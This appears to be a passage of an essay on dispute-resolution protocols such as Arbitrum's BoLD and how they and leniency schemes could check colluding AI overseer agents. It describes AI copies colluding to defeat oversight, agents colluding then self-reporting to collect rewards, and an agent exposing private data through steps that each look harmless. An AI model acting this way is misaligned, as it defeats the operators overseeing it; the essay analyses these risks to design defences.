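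Suppose nine colluders each put up a deposit. One backs a false result, and the other eight pretend to support the correct one. The first colluder then contests the eight in turn, and each of them loses on purpose, as slowly as possible, while honest participants wait. With N colluders, the delay can reach about 2N challenge periods. A period can last a week, so nine colluders could cause a delay of about 18 weeks. Because of this risk, Arbitrum let only an approved group take part.

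Running all contests at once would remove the queue, but every honest participant might then have to fight every dishonest one. With five honest participants and nine colluders, that makes 45 contests, and the honest side might run out of money before it wins.

BoLD, the replacement, requires each side to commit to the entire sequence of intermediate results. In the example above, Charlie would commit in advance to all eight running totals. Each stage then has only one correct answer, which any honest participant can give. If one supporter of the correct result goes silent, another can continue from the same point, so a colluder can no longer damage the correct side by losing on purpose. Disputes about different false claims can also proceed at the same time, and BoLD finishes within two challenge periods however many there are. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could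 delay Cartesi, a rival protocol that uses a knockout tournament, for five weeks, compared with two for BoLD.

Arbitrum has used BoLD on its main network since 12 February 2025. Anyone can dispute a result within seven days, and a dispute takes up to seven more, so a result challenged at the last minute can take up to 14 days to confirm.

Deposits limit the remaining risk that attackers exhaust the defenders' funds. Arbitrum recommends 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) to back a result, plus 555 and 79 ether for the two more detailed levels of a dispute. By its estimate, attackers must then spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend. Defenders can pool their money, but a coalition with more than 6.46 times their funds could still exhaust them. Raising this ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ether, which honest participants could hardly afford either. *BATTLE for Bitcoin*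 (2025) instead limits the burden by having the defender settle a few disputes first and use the winnings to pay for about twice as many in the next round.

Attackers might also delay the defender's moves by outbidding it for space on Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party must post at most about 60 transactions during a dispute, while a week contains about 50,000 blocks. An operator with its own server can avoid this problem by guaranteeing every overseer a way to submit challenges.

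### Judgements without a checkable last step

Refereed computation suits claims such as "this program passes its tests", if the referee can rerun any single step and get the same result. It does not suit claims such as "this action is safe" or "this explanation is misleading", because even after the parties divide them into smaller claims, the last one may still be a matter of judgement on which two honest overseers could disagree.

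A plan can also cause harm without any single step being faulty. An agent might copy a database to a backup server, open that server to a contractor and later extend the contractor's access to the public. Each step might look acceptable on its own, but together they expose private data. Charlie could agree with every step and still be right to object to the plan.

Schemes for such disputes fall back on votes. *Accord* (2026) describes a client and a software developer who disagree about whether the developer delivered the agreed work. Jurors decide who gets 2,000 dollars' worth of digital currency, and a juror who votes with the final ruling earns about 7 dollars' worth plus a share of other jurors' penalties. *Accord* assumes that honest jurors hold most of the stake, and warns users not to bring disputes worth more than the cost of buying a majority or bribing the jurors, whichever is cheaper.

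An operator can still separate the checkable parts of a case from the rest. Overseers might use a refereed procedure to settle which files an agent changed, then vote on whether the changes were acceptable. One honest member is enough to ensure that the facts are settled correctly, but the final judgement depends on the vote.

### Would a reward for confessing split the coalition?

Competition authorities face a similar problem with secret cartels, and many offer leniency to the first member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* gives the example of MAN, a truck maker that avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. The paper proposes rewarding AI agents that report collusion they took part in, with larger rewards for earlier reports, and offering bounties to outside agents that detect collusion.

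Suppose four colluding overseers expect to gain 120 credits in total, or 30 each. The operator offers 100 credits to the first to report the plan, cancels the gain and fines the other three 60 each. If the overseers come from different developers and care only about their own credit, each prefers 100 to 30 and has reason to fear that another will report first, so the collusion should fail.

Now suppose that the four are copies of one model and care about their combined credit. A report brings them 100 − 180 = −80, while silence brings 120, so none of them reports. To change this, the operator would have to offer more than 300 credits, but the copies could then earn more than 120 by colluding in order to report themselves. In general, a coalition that pools its credits reports only if reporting pays better than silence, and it colludes only if silence pays better than honesty. Any reward large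 enough to make it report therefore also makes colluding in order to report more profitable than honesty. The paper mentions a related danger, that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards.

Scoring the copies separately might not stop them from colluding either, because a copy may expect the others to choose as it does. If all four report, each has a one-in-four chance of being first and loses 20 credits on average, whereas each gains 30 if all stay silent. A copy that reasons this way will stay silent, although one that treats the others' choices as fixed will report.

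Copies that vote alike without a plan may also have nothing to confess. Leniency is therefore most useful against coalitions whose members have different owners or goals. Against copies of one model, the operator would do better to offer the bounty to an unrelated model that can read the voting records. The operator should pay only for reports it can verify, since agents may file false ones against their rivals.
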